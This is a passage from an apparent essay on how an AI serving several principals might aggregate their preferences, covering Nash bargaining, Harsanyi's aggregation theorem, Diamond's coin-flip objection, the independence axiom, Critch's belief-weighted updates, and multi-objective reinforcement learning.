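Averaging the sum of logarithms also makes an AI override its principals when fairness isn't at stake. Suppose a coin flip gives both principals 0.9 or both 0.1. They always end up equal, and both prefer the flip to a sure 0.45. The flip's average sum of logarithms is again about −2.41, so the AI again refuses it. The concave function penalizes risk in addition to any risk aversion already included in the principals' utilities.

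In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) defends a class of criteria that avoid this. For each outcome, these criteria find the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, called the *equally-distributed equivalent*, and then take the expected value of these levels. For the logarithmic rule, the equivalent is the geometric mean, so Fan and colleagues maximize this criterion. The shared gamble now scores 0.5, and the AI accepts it. The unequal flip between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.3, so the AI still prefers the sure 0.45. Fleurbaey explains that such a criterion works like one based on prospects when the risk creates no inequality, and like one based on outcomes when the final distribution of well-being is known in advance and chance only decides who gets which place in it.

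For an AI meant to compromise between principals, the geometric mean therefore seems a better choice than the sum of logarithms if the builders want a rule on outcomes. The two rank outcomes the same way when no chance is involved. The geometric mean also gives less extreme weight to small risks, because an outcome in which one principal gets nothing scores 0 rather than minus infinity.

### When only a lottery is acceptable

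Some conflicts have no outcome that partly satisfies both sides. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Wei Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and an even split gives each of them 0. They still have reason to cooperate, because both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war.

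Suppose they merge into a single AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. This AI pursues whichever goal is likelier to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If paperclips would succeed with probability 0.90 and staples with probability 0.89, it makes paperclips, and the staple AI gets nothing. Knowing this in advance, the staple AI refuses to merge. In Dai's view, it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. (That depends on what it could expect on its own. If it had a 30% chance of winning a war, a merger that gave it 40% would already be an improvement.)

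Applying a concave function to the utilities of each outcome doesn't help. Every successful outcome is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a symmetric function gives these the same score. With square roots, the merged AI again pursues the likelier goal. With logarithms, every available outcome scores minus infinity, so the AI has no basis for choosing. Maximizing the Nash product of expected utilities does produce an acceptable plan. If the AI pursues paperclips with probability q, the product is 0.90q × 0.89(1−q), which is highest at q = 1/2. The two original AIs' goals then have success probabilities of 0.45 and 0.445.

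Here a fair chance of winning is the most that any objective could offer both sides. Dai saw the case as evidence that the usual theory of rational choice, designed for individuals, may not suit an AI that represents a group. Under that theory, a lottery can't be better than its best prize, but only a lottery is acceptable to both of these AIs.

In his other example, two AIs find a safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% chance. It expects only 1.35 from trying one, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe alone even though both original AIs would rather have tried. So an AI that maximizes a weighted sum can still override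 a unanimous preference if it averages its principals' differing beliefs.

### Diamond's objection to the sum

Economists have argued about the value of such lotteries since the 1960s. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, responded to John Harsanyi's theorem that a consistent social planner who respects everyone's preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. As Epstein and Segal retell his example, a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens can either give the good to A or flip a coin to decide who gets it. With equal weights, the sum is the same for both policies. Many people still think the coin flip is strictly better, because it gives B a chance.

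Epstein and Segal built a rule around this judgment. Alongside respect for unanimous preferences and a technical continuity condition, they require two things whenever society is indifferent between two options:

1. Swapping the options' probabilities in a lottery makes no difference. For example, a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with chances of 2/3 and 1/3.
2. If some people prefer one option and others prefer the other, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either.

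They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two people treated alike, their main example is

λ(uA² + uB²) + 2uA·uB,

where uA and uB are expected utilities, scaled to be positive, and λ is at least 0 and below 1. At λ = 0, this is twice the Nash product. As λ approaches 1, it approaches (uA + uB)², which ranks policies exactly as the plain sum does. At λ = 0.5, giving A the good scores 0.5 and the coin flip scores 0.75. In effect, the function rewards a high average utility and subtracts a penalty for differences between people's prospects.

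On the straight frontier of the divisible example, the quadratic rule reaches its maximum at equal prospects for every λ below 1. But values of λ near 1 give little protection against a corner solution. At λ = 0.9, multiplying A's utility by 1.12 is enough to make the rule give A everything.

Diamond's example allows no compromise because the good is indivisible. The quadratic rule meets his objection by equalizing prospects, but it depends only on expected utilities, so it ranks an even split of a divisible resource and a coin flip for all of it equally. Someone persuaded by Diamond's argument can still want more than the quadratic rule provides.

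### Is the coin flip worth anything?

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, thinks Diamond's intuition is mostly mistaken. When two parties want one indivisible item, an arbitrator who maximizes the Nash product strictly prefers a coin flip to giving the item to either party. An arbitrator who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions would never have that preference. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) extends the point to every bargaining rule that requires equal prospects.

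According to Peitler, the coin flip appeals to people for reasons we should set aside. They may care about the procedure itself, and the loser of a public flip may feel better treated than someone passed over without one. In that case the public flip is a different outcome, with higher utilities, so even a consistent arbitrator can prefer it. A flip is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it keeps a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend. Peitler removes these influences by asking the reader to imagine an unbiased arbitrator flipping the coin in secret. He adds that fairness can mean giving everyone equal consideration, and notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of its cases.

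The thought experiment is a good test of whether a lottery has value in itself, but a real AI could still be biased. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other way could guard against "partiality and oppression". A lottery at least prevents a small error in an AI's utility estimates from favoring the same principal every time.

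Peitler's own proposal is an equally weighted sum with range normalization, except that each party's zero is the disagreement point. This sum still leaves every split of the divisible resource tied, whereas the rule on outcomes selects the even split. Like his sum, the rule on outcomes satisfies his requirement that a lottery never be strictly better than all its prizes, because it scores a lottery by the average score of its outcomes.

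### Why no smooth rule passes both tests

No continuous rule can rank the split strictly above the coin flip without sometimes overriding a unanimous preference. Suppose a rule scores a sure (0.5, 0.5) above a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because its scores change continuously, it also scores a sure (0.5−ε, 0.5−ε) above the flip for some small ε > 0. But both principals expect 0.5 from the flip, so both prefer it.

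Builders can avoid this problem with a tie-breaker. The AI could first maximize the Nash product of expected utilities, then choose the tied policy that scores highest under a rule applied to outcomes. It would never choose a policy if everyone preferred another, and in the divisible example it would split the resource. However, the tie-breaker helps the compromise only when it ties exactly with the coin flip. If splitting the resource wasted 1% of it, the AI would flip the coin.

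A more robust option is to restrict which lotteries the AI may use. Fair-division researchers have developed "best of both worlds" methods, which *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* describes as combining exact fairness in expectation with a looser standard of fairness in every outcome. A builder could similarly require every possible outcome to give each principal a utility of at least 0.3, and have the AI maximize the Nash product of expected utilities within that limit. The AI could then draw between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), but not between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). It would still override the principals when they all wanted a riskier draw, but only to keep any of them from falling below a floor the builder had set openly.

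The table compares the three basic objectives, assuming that the principals agree on the probabilities and that the concave rules use the Nash product or its logarithm.

| Objective | Picks the even split over the coin flip? | Respects unanimous preferences over lotteries? | Avoids corners on a flat frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No, the two tie | Yes | No, except by luck in a tie |
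| Rule on expected utilities, W(E[u]) | No, the two tie | Yes | In prospects, but the AI may draw between corners |
| Rule on outcomes, E[W(u)] | Yes | No | Yes, if an outcome that benefits everyone is available |

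## The consistency argument for the weighted sum, and the replies

A weighted sum handles flat frontiers badly, but the best-known argument for it doesn't depend on the outcomes it picks. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that a society must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it chooses consistently under uncertainty and respects their unanimous preferences. The same reasoning applies to an AI with several principals, so anyone who prefers another rule has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

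### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each principal's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. The AI's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every principal finds two lotteries equally good, so does the AI.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) lists four axioms. Completeness requires a ranking of any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cyclic rankings. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. The fourth axiom, independence, is the most problematic and is discussed separately below.

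Their proof divides fruit between two people, but it works just as well for A and B. Let V(a, s) be the AI's utility for an outcome worth a to A and s to B, with both scales running from 0 to 1 and V(0, 0) set to 0. Compare two lotteries:

- an even chance of (a, s) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, s)

A expects a/2 from either lottery and B expects s/2, so both are indifferent, and the AI must be too. Because the AI values a lottery at the average of its prizes, it follows that

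V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s).

Next, compare (a, 0) for certain with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and otherwise (0, 0). Both principals are again indifferent, so V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). The same step for B gives

V(a, s) = a·V(1, 0) + s·V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum whose weights are the values the AI puts on fully satisfying A alone and B alone. The first comparison rules out concern for equality. If a and s are equal, A and B always end up with equal utility in the first lottery and never do in the second. Both are indifferent between the lotteries, so under the premises the AI must be indifferent too.

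The proof assumes that outcomes such as (a, 0) exist. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a proof that works for any finite list of outcomes. If the AI's utility were not a weighted sum plus a constant, one could shift a little probability among the outcomes and change the AI's expected utility without changing any principal's.

The third premise alone puts few limits on the weights. Even an AI that minimized the sum of utilities would satisfy it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out what stronger versions add. If the AI never ranks one lottery below another when every principal finds the first at least as good, no weight can be negative. If the AI also prefers the first whenever at least one principal strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the second, all weights are positive. If each principal cares about something that leaves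 all the others indifferent, the preferences determine the weights up to a common factor. None of these conditions determines which weights are fair, and an AI with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 that gives A the whole resource satisfies every premise.

The utilities in the theorem also needn't measure how well off anyone is. The economist Amartya Sen pressed this objection against Harsanyi, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain it in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the first $500 adds more to that person's utility than the second. But this only restates the choice between the lotteries, and doesn't establish that the first $500 adds more to the person's well-being.

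The gap matters when an AI divides a resource. Suppose two principals each have well-being equal to their share, but both are risk-averse and have utility equal to the square root of that share. With equal weights, the sum is √x + √(1−x), where x is the first principal's share, and it is largest at an even split. The AI is maximizing a sum of utilities, but that sum is a concave function of well-being. The theorem therefore allows the AI to be as averse to inequality in well-being as the principals are to risk. On a flat frontier, the principals are not risk-averse about the resource, so the theorem gives the AI no reason to prefer a split.

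### An AI that serves everyone

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the theorem to argue about how a powerful AI should combine everyone's preferences. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Many readers disliked adding up utilities, and the post responds that any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone.

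Harsanyi's third premise is about indifference, and someone might reject it because they see no harm in an AI having its own preferences about things nobody else cares about. The post therefore starts from a premise that is harder to reject, which is that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI. It also assumes that everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way.

An AI with preferences of its own can choose an option that every principal considers worse. Suppose the principals are all indifferent between P and Q, but the AI values Q at 0.1 more than P. Everyone, including the AI, prefers R to S, and the AI values R at 1 more than S. The AI must choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 5% chance of R and otherwise P, and the second gives a 5% chance of S and otherwise Q. Every principal prefers the first. The AI chooses the second, because getting Q instead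 of P adds 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to its expected utility, while getting R instead of S would add only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The same conflict arises however weak the AI's preference for Q is, provided the chance of R or S is small enough.

According to the post, equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already include that aversion. An extra term for equality would count that aversion twice and could make the AI do something that humanity unanimously opposes.

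The argument is sound for an AI that satisfies the axioms. Concave rules on outcomes satisfy them, and these rules sometimes override a preference that all the principals share. But an AI that maximizes the Nash product of expected utilities over whole policies never does this. It violates the axioms instead, so the warning that every alternative to the sum can hurt everyone doesn't apply to it.

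One commenter on the post considers an AI that overrides people, then adds an exception telling it to pick whatever option is best for everyone, if there is one. The exception would clearly improve the AI, but the improved AI would no longer satisfy the axioms. The commenter counts this against the original AI, which must have been worse than an inconsistent one. The example also implies that violating the axioms can be less bad than satisfying them. Another commenter objects to the post's tone, pointing out that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion are free to say which premise they reject. Defenders of the Nash product reject independence.

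### The independence axiom and a couple's move

Suppose someone prefers lottery L to lottery M. Under the *independence axiom*, mixing the same chance of a third lottery N into both doesn't change the preference. In symbols, for any probability p above 0, L is better than M exactly when

pL + (1−p)N is better than pM + (1−p)N.

The reasoning behind the axiom is that if N happens, the choice between L and M makes no difference. So only the case in which N doesn't happen should count, and in that case the choice is between L and M.

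Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom for agents that bargain among several interests, using the example of a married couple. Alice and Bob are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. As an illustration, suppose Alice values Atlanta at 1 and both Boston and California at 0.5, while Bob values Atlanta at 0.15, Boston at 0.35 and California at 1. The chance of the job offer is 80%.

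| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.498 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.435 |

If California is not an option, the product is higher for Boston, because moving there instead of Atlanta more than doubles Bob's utility and only halves Alice's. With an 80% chance of California, the product is higher with Atlanta as the fallback. Bob already expects to do well, so choosing Boston as the fallback would raise his expected utility by only 5%, while choosing Atlanta would raise Alice's by 20%. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence.

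Under a weighted sum, California would add the same amount to both plans and couldn't change their order. Letting the couple draw lots doesn't remove the conflict either. When California is unavailable, the product is highest, at 0.189, if they go to Atlanta with probability 0.375 and to Boston otherwise. With the 80% chance of California, the product is highest if they choose Atlanta as the fallback for certain.

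### Money pumps and keeping to the plan

The usual objection to violating independence is that it lets others exploit you. A *money pump* is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that leaves them worse off than refusing them all. Suppose Alice and Bob choose Atlanta as their fallback and the job offer then falls through. Someone offers to switch their move to Boston for a penny. If they apply the product to the remaining options, Boston scores 0.175 and Atlanta 0.150, so they pay. Both are now worse off by a penny than if they had chosen Boston as the fallback at the start.

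The problem is worse on a flat frontier. Mongin and Pivato recall Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one present for two children and prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. Suppose she maximizes the product of the children's expected utilities, and the first child wins the toss. If she applies her rule again before handing over the present, giving it to the first child has a product of 0, and tossing again has a product of 0.25. Even if each toss used up 1% of the present's value, tossing again would always have a higher product than stopping, and neither child would ever get the present.

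Garrabrant replies that the couple shouldn't apply the rule again. They chose a plan that covered every case, and Atlanta was the right choice if there was no job offer because Bob stood to gain so much if there was one. When the offer falls through, they keep to the plan and turn down the penny trade. If they never discussed the fallback, they can work out what they would have agreed to and do that. The mother can likewise give the present to the first child because that was her plan.

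An agent that keeps to its plan avoids the pump, but only if it remembers which chances it once had. Alice and Bob can't tell from their present options alone whether to move to Atlanta or Boston. If they don't draw lots, then with the numbers above, Atlanta is the better fallback when the chance of California was ever more than about 6%, and Boston is better when it was always lower.

They must also decide how far back to count earlier chances. Diamond wanted a coin toss to decide who gets an indivisible good. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi replied that a "great lottery of life" had already given both people an equal chance of being the favored one. If that lottery counts, the mother doesn't need to toss a coin. For an AI, the natural starting point is when its principals agree on a policy, because earlier chances were not part of any deal between them. This starting point is a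 convention, but the principals can put it in writing.

Bob may also regret the plan. Once the job offer has fallen through, he would get 0.35 in Boston and only 0.15 in Atlanta. An AI may be harder to talk out of an agreement than a spouse, provided the disappointed party can't switch it off. A commenter on the LessWrong post worries about people who study an AI's design in advance and try to shut the project down if they find they will lose. If the plan includes a random draw, nobody should be able to predict the result until the agreement binds everyone.

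Critics make the different objection that the couple's rule is a decision procedure, not a preference. In their view, a group may have good practical reasons for an inconsistent procedure, such as limited information or the need to keep its members honest. But calling the procedure a kind of rationality suggests that it competes with expected-utility theory, when each member of the couple may follow that theory perfectly. In a similar exchange in the LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that if people can get what they jointly want only by tossing a coin and then building a consistent AI, that AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. Another asks what joint preferences are supposed to be.

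The critics seem right about the word, but their point also weakens the case for Harsanyi's second premise. If only Alice and Bob have preferences and the AI carries out their agreement, it is unclear why the AI should choose between lotteries as a single person would. The remaining, practical reason is that inconsistent agents can lose money, but an AI that keeps to its plan doesn't lose money in this way.

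### Bargaining once and freezing the weights

As a compromise, the AI could keep both the bargain and the axioms by maximizing the Nash product once, over whole policies, and maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights from then on. Each principal's weight would be 1 divided by its gain under the policy chosen in the first step.

For Alice and Bob, the bargain gives expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.83. The weights are 1/0.6 and 1/0.83, or 0.58 and 0.42 after scaling to add up to 1. With these weights, California scores 0.71, Atlanta 0.64 and Boston 0.44, so the AI moves the couple to California if it can and to Atlanta otherwise. It ranks Atlanta above Boston whatever the chance of California was, so it satisfies independence and doesn't need to remember the 80%. It also respects unanimous preferences, as does any AI that maximizes a sum with positive weights.

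Freezing the weights works here because the chosen plan is a vertex. If California had never been possible, the bargain would have been a draw with a 0.375 chance of Atlanta, worth 0.6875 to Alice and 0.275 to Bob. The frozen weights would then be 2/7 and 5/7, under which Atlanta and Boston both score 0.393, so the weighted sum would not single out that draw. In the divisible example, the frozen weights are equal, so all the splits tie again.

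The AI must therefore also store the chosen policy. This doesn't make it inconsistent, because an agent indifferent between several options can pick any of them. But an AI that puts its objective first will keep to the stored policy only while the tie is exact. If a slightly different use of the resource would raise the weighted sum by 0.1%, it will abandon the even split. Builders can instead tell the AI to keep to the stored policy despite such gains, but then the compromise depends on that policy rather than on the weighted sum.

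Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notices the same gap and suggests changing the principals' utilities very slightly, so that the frontier curves. In the divisible example, adding 0.01·x(1−x) to each utility gives the equally weighted sum a unique maximum at the even split. But such a slight curve gives little protection against errors in estimating the utilities. If the builders overestimate A's utility by 2%, the AI gives A 99.5% of the resource. The split is robust only if the adjustment is large compared with the likely errors, and an adjustment that large is no longer a small change to what the principals want.

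Frozen weights also apply to choices that Alice and Bob didn't consider when they bargained. If they later have savings to divide, and both value money at the same constant rate, an AI that gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.58 and Bob's 0.42 will give all the savings to Alice. They could bargain again over the savings, but each new bargain brings back the inconsistency that freezing the weights was meant to remove.

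### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. People often disagree about probabilities, and then the theorem's premises can contradict one another. Mongin and Pivato present a theorem that Mongin proved in 1995 using Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, in which the probabilities come from each person's own beliefs. Suppose two principals satisfy Savage's axioms and have different utilities and different beliefs, but rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then no AI can both satisfy the axioms and respect the principals' unanimous preferences.

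One response is to question the unanimity. In Critch and Russell's cake bet, Alice (90% sure of red) and Bob (90% sure of green) each expect a utility of 27, although their combined utility is never more than 30. They both accept the bet only because they have different beliefs about the color. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimous preferences should bind only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Mongin and Pivato report that, with this weaker premise, the AI maximizes a weighted sum of utilities using a weighted average of the principals' beliefs. With equal weights throughout, the robot thinks red and green are equally likely. By its estimate, the bet is worth 15 to each principal and half a cake is worth 20, so it cuts the cake.

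Averaging beliefs can discard evidence, though. Mongin and Pivato describe three possible states, to which A and B both initially give probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A then learns that the third state is false, and B learns that the first is false. A is now 96% sure of the first state, and B is 96% sure of the third. Averaging their beliefs gives the second state only 4%, even though their combined evidence proves it is the true one. An AI that can ask its principals for their reasons shouldn't just average their beliefs. A LessWrong commenter goes further and suggests that a capable AI could form better estimates than anyone else, and then respect what people would unanimously want if they shared its estimates.

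### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch takes the other side and lets the principals have their bet. He assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is then efficient by their own lights exactly when, for some w between 0 and 1, it maximizes

w·E_A[uA] + (1−w)·E_B[uB],

where E_A is the average under A's beliefs and E_B the average under B's. The AI never forms a single belief of its own, so Savage's axioms don't apply to it. (If a weight is zero, ties need the same care as before.)

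To carry out such a policy, the AI has to change the weights as it makes observations. At each step,

A's current weight is proportional to w × (the probability A gave to what the AI has observed),

and B's is proportional to 1−w times the probability B gave to it. Both probabilities take the AI's own past actions as given. The AI then picks the action with the highest weighted sum, still using each principal's own beliefs to predict how well the action will serve that principal.

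The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Critch imagines a hidden coin that lands on A's side with probability w. If it does, the world works as A believes and A's utility is the right one to maximize. Otherwise, the world works as B believes and B's utility is the right one. An agent in this world would update its belief about the coin from what it saw, and that belief would equal the weight above.

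With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which are 0.9 and 0.1 after normalizing. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake. No fixed weights can give both principals an expected 27. If Alice's weight stays between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake whatever its color, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. Critch also rules out using ties at 1/3 and 2/3 to imitate the bet.

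If the principals disagreed less, the robot would still cut the cake. For example, if Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the observation would move the weights only to 0.6 and 0.4. If the principals agree completely, the weights never move and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. Maximizing the Nash product of expected utilities would also select the bet, because the bet gives 27 × 27 = 729 and cutting the cake gives 20 × 20 = 400. Any rule that always picks an efficient policy by the principals' own estimates will make bets of this kind.

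In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the update rule. It moves across a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believes that every move succeeds, while the second believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to an unintended neighboring square.

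In one run, every move succeeded. The agent set off toward the second principal's goal but turned toward the first principal's after eight moves. Eight successes have a probability of 1 under the first principal's beliefs and about 0.17 under the second's, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favor. In the other run, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to 0 and the agent headed for the second principal's goal.

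Desai and colleagues also tracked how the losing side would judge its prospects, because losing parties might be tempted to end the cooperation. They simulated 100 continuations from each point in a run. In the first run, the second principal's forecast stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second, the first principal could see after one move that its goal was lost.

The experiment confirms that an agent can carry out the rule, but the experiment is tiny, and one of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2018) pointed out that the agent plans with known models and doesn't learn. Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on an efficient policy, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favors someone else. The same reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough. One reviewer thought that the rule rewards principals for supplying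 accurate models, but Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the unsolved problems.

Almost all the weight can shift to one principal. Suppose the AI observes each day whether some event happens. Principal A gives it a 60% chance every day, principal B gives it 50%, and A is right. Each occurrence multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.2, and each absence multiplies it by 0.8. If the weights start equal and the event happens on 60 of the first 100 days, A's weight reaches 0.88. After 500 days at the same rate, B's weight is about 1 in 24,000. If both principals have logarithmic utility, each one's share of the day's resource equals its weight, so B's share shrinks too. If their utilities are linear, one occurrence, starting from equal weights, is enough to give A the whole resource that day.

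Both principals would sign the contract because each believes its own forecasts and so expects the weights to shift in its favor. But the AI ends up serving whoever forecasts better, which may be the party with more money to spend on forecasting. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled.

Builders could limit the drift by setting a minimum for each weight. With a minimum of 0.4, the robot would cut the cake in half whatever its color. Alice and Bob would each expect a utility of 20 instead of 27 and would both object beforehand, but each would receive half a cake.

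## Training an AI to pursue a compromise

Once an objective is written down, an AI still has to be trained to pursue it. A common method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the AI acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more total reward. The reward for a step normally depends only on the current situation, called the *state*, and the action the AI takes there.

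A weighted sum fits this method easily because the builders can multiply each principal's reward by its weight at every step and add the results. The Nash product is harder to use because it multiplies totals that are known only after many steps.

### The feasible set of a learning agent

Suppose an office assistant repeatedly sits idle for an hour and then chooses between a one-hour job for A and a nine-hour job for B. Each principal's utility is the fraction of the time that the assistant works for that principal. An assistant that always chooses A's job spends half its time on A, so the utilities are (0.5, 0). One that always chooses B's job spends 90% of its time on B, so the utilities are (0, 0.9).

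An agent's *state-action frequencies* are the fractions of time it spends in each state taking each action. A principal's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward the principal gets for that state and action. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that the possible frequencies form a convex polytope whose vertices correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no policy can trap the agent in one of several separate groups of states. The feasible set of utilities is a projection of this polytope, so it has flat sides too. For the assistant, the frontier is the straight line from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.9).

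With equal weights, an assistant that maximizes the sum works only for B. The Nash product is highest at the middle of the line, (0.25, 0.45).

### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single step-by-step reward can put every pair of policies in the same order as a ranking based on several principals' totals only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum. Builders who want ordinary training to maximize the Nash product therefore can't generally design a reward that ranks policies as the Nash product does.

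The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward and each principal's total are linear functions of the policy's state-action frequencies. If the ranking of policies depends only on the principals' totals, two policies that give each principal the same total must also earn the same reward. The reward therefore depends on the frequencies only through those totals, and because all of these functions are linear, it must be a weighted sum of the totals. The result is similar to Harsanyi's theorem, with policies in place of lotteries.

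The Nash product is 0 at both ends of the assistant's frontier and about 0.11 in the middle. Any reward gives the middle a value halfway between the values of the two ends, so no reward can rank the middle above both ends, as the Nash product does. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, there is also no reward equivalent to a max-min rule, a lexicographic rule, or a rule that maximizes one principal's total once another's has reached a minimum.

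A reward can still make one chosen deterministic policy optimal. The builders only have to give a reward of 0 for each action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. A robot with this reward could learn to cut the cake. But the builders would have to know the right policy already, and finding it is usually the purpose of training. The reward also doesn't distinguish small mistakes from large ones. If the right action is an even split, giving A 52% earns −1, the same as giving A everything. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

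No reward makes a randomizing policy the only optimal one, for the same reason that a lottery never has a higher expected weighted sum than its best prize. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

### Weights that move during training

The theorem rules out a fixed reward, but the builders can change the reward as the agent learns. Skalse and Abate suggest this approach for any objective that varies smoothly with the principals' totals. For the Nash product, the direction of steepest improvement, or gradient, is

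∇(log gA + log gB) = ∇gA/gA + ∇gB/gB,

where gA and gB are the principals' gains, so the weights are again 1/gA and 1/gB. Training therefore repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate each principal's gain.
2. Set each principal's weight to 1 divided by its gain.
3. Improve the policy slightly on the weighted sum with these weights, then start again.

In the divisible example, suppose the AI starts by giving A 90% of the resource. The weights are 1.11 for A and 10 for B, so moving a small amount to B raises the objective. If each step changes A's share by 0.01 times the slope of the objective, the share falls from 0.90 to 0.81, then to 0.77 and 0.74, and it approaches 0.5. With a fixed weight of 0.51 on A, the slope is always 0.02, and A's share rises until B has nothing.

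*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes the gradient as a reward that depends on the current policy. Each update can use ordinary methods, but the agent must keep estimating how often it visits each state and takes each action. Errors in these estimates matter most for a principal with a small gain. If B's true gain is 0.02 but the estimate is 0.01, B's weight is 100 instead of 50.

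*APPA* (2026) uses a related method to train language models on feedback from several groups. It gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so no weight can grow without limit.

Changing the weights during training can still fail to protect an objective. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small update improves an objective if answers that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective, and worsens it if the two scores are negatively correlated. Lu and Jiang trained language models for accuracy, brevity and clarity using nine ways of combining objectives, some with fixed weights and some with changing ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn and the other eight improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base,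 only the fixed weighted sum had this problem.

The paper's method raises an objective's weight when its correlation with the training signal becomes too low. On a set of mathematics problems, its final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the fixed weighted sum. The experiment is better evidence about training difficulties than about compromise, because accuracy and clarity can improve together, whereas principals on the Pareto frontier can't all gain.

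### Averaging the corners

The *Frank–Wolfe algorithm* also uses moving weights, but at each step it finds the best policy for the current weights and adds it to a mixture, rather than improving a single policy slightly. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) divides each round into estimating how often the current mixture visits each state and solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the gradient as the reward.

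The table shows a run that starts from (0.9, 0.1) on the divisible example. The average gives equal weight to the starting policy and every policy found later.

| Round | Current utilities (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Best policy's utilities | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | 1.11, 10.00 | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.55) | 2.22, 1.82 | (1, 0) | (0.63, 0.37) |
| 3 | (0.63, 0.37) | 1.58, 2.73 | (0, 1) | (0.475, 0.525) |
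| 4 | (0.475, 0.525) | 2.11, 1.90 | (1, 0) | (0.58, 0.42) |

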